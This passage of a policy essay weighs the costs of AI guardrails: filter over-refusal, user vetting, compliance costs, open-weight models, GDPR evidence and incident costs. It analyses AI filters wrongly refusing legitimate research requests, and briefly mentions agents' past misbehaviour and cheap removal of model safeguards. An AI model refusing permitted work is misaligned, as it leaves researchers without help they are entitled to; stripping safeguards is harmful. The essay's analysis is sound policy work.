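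Most of the requests that even a very accurate filter refuses will be legitimate, because so few users are malicious. Suppose 1 in 10,000 biology requests is malicious and the filter wrongly refuses 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it refuses about 10,000 legitimate ones to stop at most 100 malicious ones. If each wrongful refusal wastes $20 of a researcher's time, the total cost is $200,000. That is well worth paying if the filter has any realistic chance of preventing a pandemic, but not if malicious users can get the same answers from an open-weight model.

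### Wider access for vetted users

Developers can reduce the damage by giving vetted users a less restricted model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and OpenAI runs a similar programme for trusted security teams. Checking users' identity in advance works better than letting them state their purpose in the conversation, since stating a purpose made refusals more likely in the competition data.

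Vetting leaves the burden of guardrails on those who haven't been approved, as Hugging Face found when it came under attack in July. A university hospital can prove its identity more easily than a student or an independent researcher can, so vetting favours established institutions. There is little public evidence on how many people apply, how long approval takes or how many are turned down.

Vetting can also fail if the developer checks only the organisation that holds the account. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that some suspicious requests reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Anthropic could identify the platform but not necessarily the person making each request.

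*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests judging a request by its technical content instead of its topic or the user's stated intent. A model would weigh how much its answer would help an attacker against how much it would help a defender, and consider how often legitimate users make the same request. This would help people who never get into a vetted programme, so it seems a useful addition to vetting.

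### Small companies

Frontier AI laws mostly spare small companies. SB 53 and the Illinois law put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations does not depend on revenue, so a start-up with few customers could cross it, and more start-ups will as computing gets cheaper.

Fixed compliance costs favour the largest of the companies covered. The Future Society estimates that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations costs about 33 times as much to build as one trained with 10²⁴, but only 1.7 times as much to keep compliant. The smaller model's developer therefore spends about 19 times as large a share of its investment on compliance. But a company that can raise €60 million to build a model can probably raise another €820,000 for compliance. The main barrier to entering the frontier market is the cost of chips and staff.

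The burden is more serious for a small company that sells a high-risk product under the AI Act. CEPS estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. For a company with €2 million in annual revenue, setup alone would take 10% to 17% of that revenue. An industry op-ed, The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, puts the initial cost for a company with 50 workers at €320,000 to €600,000. These costs come from rules for products such as medical software and hiring tools, so they aren't an argument against testing whether frontier models can help people build weapons.

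LawAI (2026) proposes that some rules take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work, which would help small companies in particular. This makes sense for documentation rules but would be a poor fit for rules meant to prevent catastrophe, because the models able to do the paperwork might be the same ones those rules need to cover.

### Open-weight models

Many guardrails depend on the developer still being able to watch for misuse, close accounts, improve a filter or withdraw the model after release. The developer of an open-weight model can't do any of this, and may never hear about an incident it is supposed to report.

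The AI Act exempts open-source models from some transparency duties unless they pose systemic risk, as TechRepublic explains. A lawyer it quotes asks whether someone who adapts an open-source model for a particular task becomes its legal provider. The Commission's 2025 guidelines gave a partial answer: the adapter usually becomes the provider if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less, so someone who makes a model dangerous this way will usually stay below that threshold.

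CCIA, the technology trade association, makes a similar complaint about the California and New York bills, which focus on large developers even though others can modify a model and make it less safe. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) reports that downstream companies struggle to get the compliance information they need when they build high-risk systems with open-source models.

Holding the original developer responsible for every later change would effectively ban powerful open-weight models, since no developer could meet that duty. Exempting developers would leave the public unprotected. Legislators could instead require developers to meet nearly all their duties before release, including testing how easily someone could remove the safeguards, and make those who modify and distribute a model responsible for their changes. This would still restrict open developers more than closed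 ones, because open developers get only one chance to find a fault.

### What the EU's data protection law did

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers a comparison with AI laws. Claims about GDPR are based on measurements, unlike most claims about AI regulation.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of available apps, while launches of new ones fell by half. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) found that after the law took effect, European start-ups had 17.6% fewer venture capital deals relative to American ones, and the average deal was 39.6% smaller. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023)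 found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% within a week of the law taking effect. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, although most of the change had faded by the end of the year.

These are large effects, and they show that a law can unintentionally hurt small companies. But GDPR covered almost anyone who handled Europeans' personal data, including a student with a single app. A frontier law that covers 15 developers can't directly drive out a million apps, though it could hurt start-ups that build on frontier models if it delayed those models or raised their prices. Some of the apps that disappeared may have depended on collecting data in ways GDPR was meant to stop, so losing them may not have been entirely harmful. The GDPR results are a better guide to the AI Act's high-risk rules,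 which reach small companies, than to SB 53.

### Trust, and what incidents cost

Supporters of regulation reply that people will use AI more if they trust it. Niestadt cites scholars who argue that the AI Act could increase public trust and make companies more confident about innovating, but this is their opinion rather than a measured effect. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 survey of 17 countries, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues found that three-quarters of people would be more willing to trust an AI system if assurance mechanisms were in place. But people often say in surveys that they care about safety and then choose the most convenient product.

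Better evidence comes from restaurants. Los Angeles County began making them display hygiene grades in 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that an A raised a restaurant's revenue by 5.7%. Diners could read the grade from the street. Assurance has to be visible to customers to win them, but AI customers have nothing as simple as a posted grade, and under the Accord a company doesn't have to publish what its auditor finds.

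Avoiding incidents is a more certain benefit to companies, though nobody has published the total cost of the 2026 incidents. In October, OpenAI was using about 7,000 specialised chips to search for past misbehaviour by its agents. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the search cost about $500,000 a day. In less than four days, that would exceed The Future Society's estimate of the entire cost of compliance for a frontier model. OpenAI also had to notify more than 100 organisations, answer subpoenas and shelve a model. Staff could have avoided much of this cost by stopping one test in June.

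### Comparing the mechanisms

| Mechanism | Published estimate of a developer's cost | Who else bears a cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary commitments** | No figure | Few others |
| **Government testing** | No figure | Customers who wait, and taxpayers |
| **Independent audits** | €100,000 to €410,000 for an outside evaluation of one model (The Future Society); no figure for auditing a whole company | Few others |
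| **Licensed private regulators** | No figure | Taxpayers, who pay for supervision |
| **EU rules for general-purpose models** | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model (The Future Society) | Open-weight developers' users |
| **New York's RAISE Act, 2025 bill** | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year (Rinehart) | Taxpayers |
| **Liability and insurance** | No figure | Customers, through prices |
| **Incident reporting** | No figure | Officials who sort the reports |
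| **Slowing or pausing** | No figure | Customers and investors |

Published cost figures exist only for the guardrails that consist mostly of paperwork. A government that added up these figures would conclude that guardrails cost almost nothing. That is roughly right for a transparency law but wrong for a long pause.

### Measurement and assertion

Much of the argument over lost innovation is not based on measurements. The Civitas Institute claims that an AI lab couldn't afford to comply with even a few state obligations, which is hard to reconcile with any of the estimates above. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) relies on PerceptIn, a self-driving vehicle start-up that closed after compliance costs exceeded $344,000 per project. That is a real loss, but of one company in a different industry. On the other side, Bores offers no measurement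 either when he asserts, in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, that his bill would prevent dangerous releases without harming innovation.

Claims that guardrails have prevented harm are weaker still. Anthropic blocked the researchers whose work resembled bioweapons research, but it doesn't know whether they meant harm. One had asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus, and the proposal could have been legitimate science. Britain's AI Security Institute has measured how much longer its experts now need to defeat a model's safeguards. That shows the safeguards have improved, but not how many attackers gave up.

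Developers could measure their filters' mistaken refusals with little work, though nobody can count the catastrophes those filters may have prevented. A company could give outside biologists a random sample of 1,000 refused requests, with the users' names removed, and publish how many the biologists considered harmless. At ten minutes per request, the review would take about 170 hours.
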